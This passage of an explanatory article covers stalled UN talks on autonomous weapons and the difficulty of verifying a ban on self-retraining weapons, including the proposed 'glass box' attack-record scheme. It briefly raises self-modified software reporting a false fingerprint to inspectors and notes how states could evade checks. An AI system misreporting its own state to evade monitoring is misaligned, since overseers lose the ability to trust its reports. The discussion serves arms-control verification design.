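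In a brief statement at the same meeting, China supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not mention evolution. Britain wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol and argued that another mandate only for discussion would solve nothing. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, Turkey insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

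Supporters of a treaty are in a large majority, though the counts differ. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour during the conference, while LB.ua gives more than 100 and lists Ukraine among those that supported or would accept a protocol. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could move the talks there, but a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

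Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference did not change the rules for a state that wants to field a self-modifying weapon in the next two years. Article 36, the existing law of war and any rules the state has made for itself still apply.

### Why inspectors can't simply look at the software

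Even a binding ban on self-modification would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and could recognise an armed vehicle with no room for a crew, but a robot whose recogniser is frozen may look identical to one whose recogniser retrains every night. An inspector could compare the software's fingerprint with a registered one, but the owner could load a different version soon afterwards. Engineers on the X-62A replaced one AI pilot with another in minutes.

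Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, faced a similar problem with a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no hidden autonomous option, and thought states would reject the attempt as too intrusive. They did expect large-scale development and testing of such weapons to be hard to hide. This is less reassuring for self-modification, since a retraining program could run unnoticed on an ordinary computer.

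They therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. The operator's console would record each attack, including what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands they gave, and codes identifying them and their commander. The state would keep the record. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design everyone could inspect, would store only a fingerprint of the record and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect these fingerprints, which would tell them nothing about tactics but would let them detect whether the state had later altered a record.

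A second box on the weapon would store the time of each shot and a copy of the fingerprint sent from the console. Suppose villagers report that the example robot shot a farmer at 14:02. If the operator confirmed the target at 14:01:50 and the gun fired at 14:01:52, the two boxes should contain matching entries in that order, and the state could release the record to prove that a person gave the command. If the robot fired while its link was down, the weapon's box would contain a shot with no command from the console.

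As designed, the scheme would not detect self-modification. The record would prove that the operator confirmed the farm trailer as a target, but would not show that the recogniser had retrained itself the night before. Adding a fingerprint of the recogniser's weights to each record would be fairly easy. Inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the version that passed its weapons review, without seeing the weights. A security chip would have to take the fingerprint, because software that had changed itself might report the wrong one.

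Other problems are harder to fix. The fingerprint proves that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. A state could claim, sometimes truthfully, that the enemy had destroyed the robot and its data, or it could use robots it had never registered. Inspectors would also need enough evidence of a suspicious attack to ask for a record, and the treaty organisation that would employ them does not exist. Gubrud and Altmann present the design as a first sketch. It seems good enough to help an honest state disprove a false accusation, but much less likely to catch a state that cheats.

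Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, although it has no compliance measures. But a doctor can recognise injuries from a blinding laser, whereas nobody can tell from a shell crater whether the recogniser that fired at a trailer had rewritten itself or was still the version that the lawyers approved.
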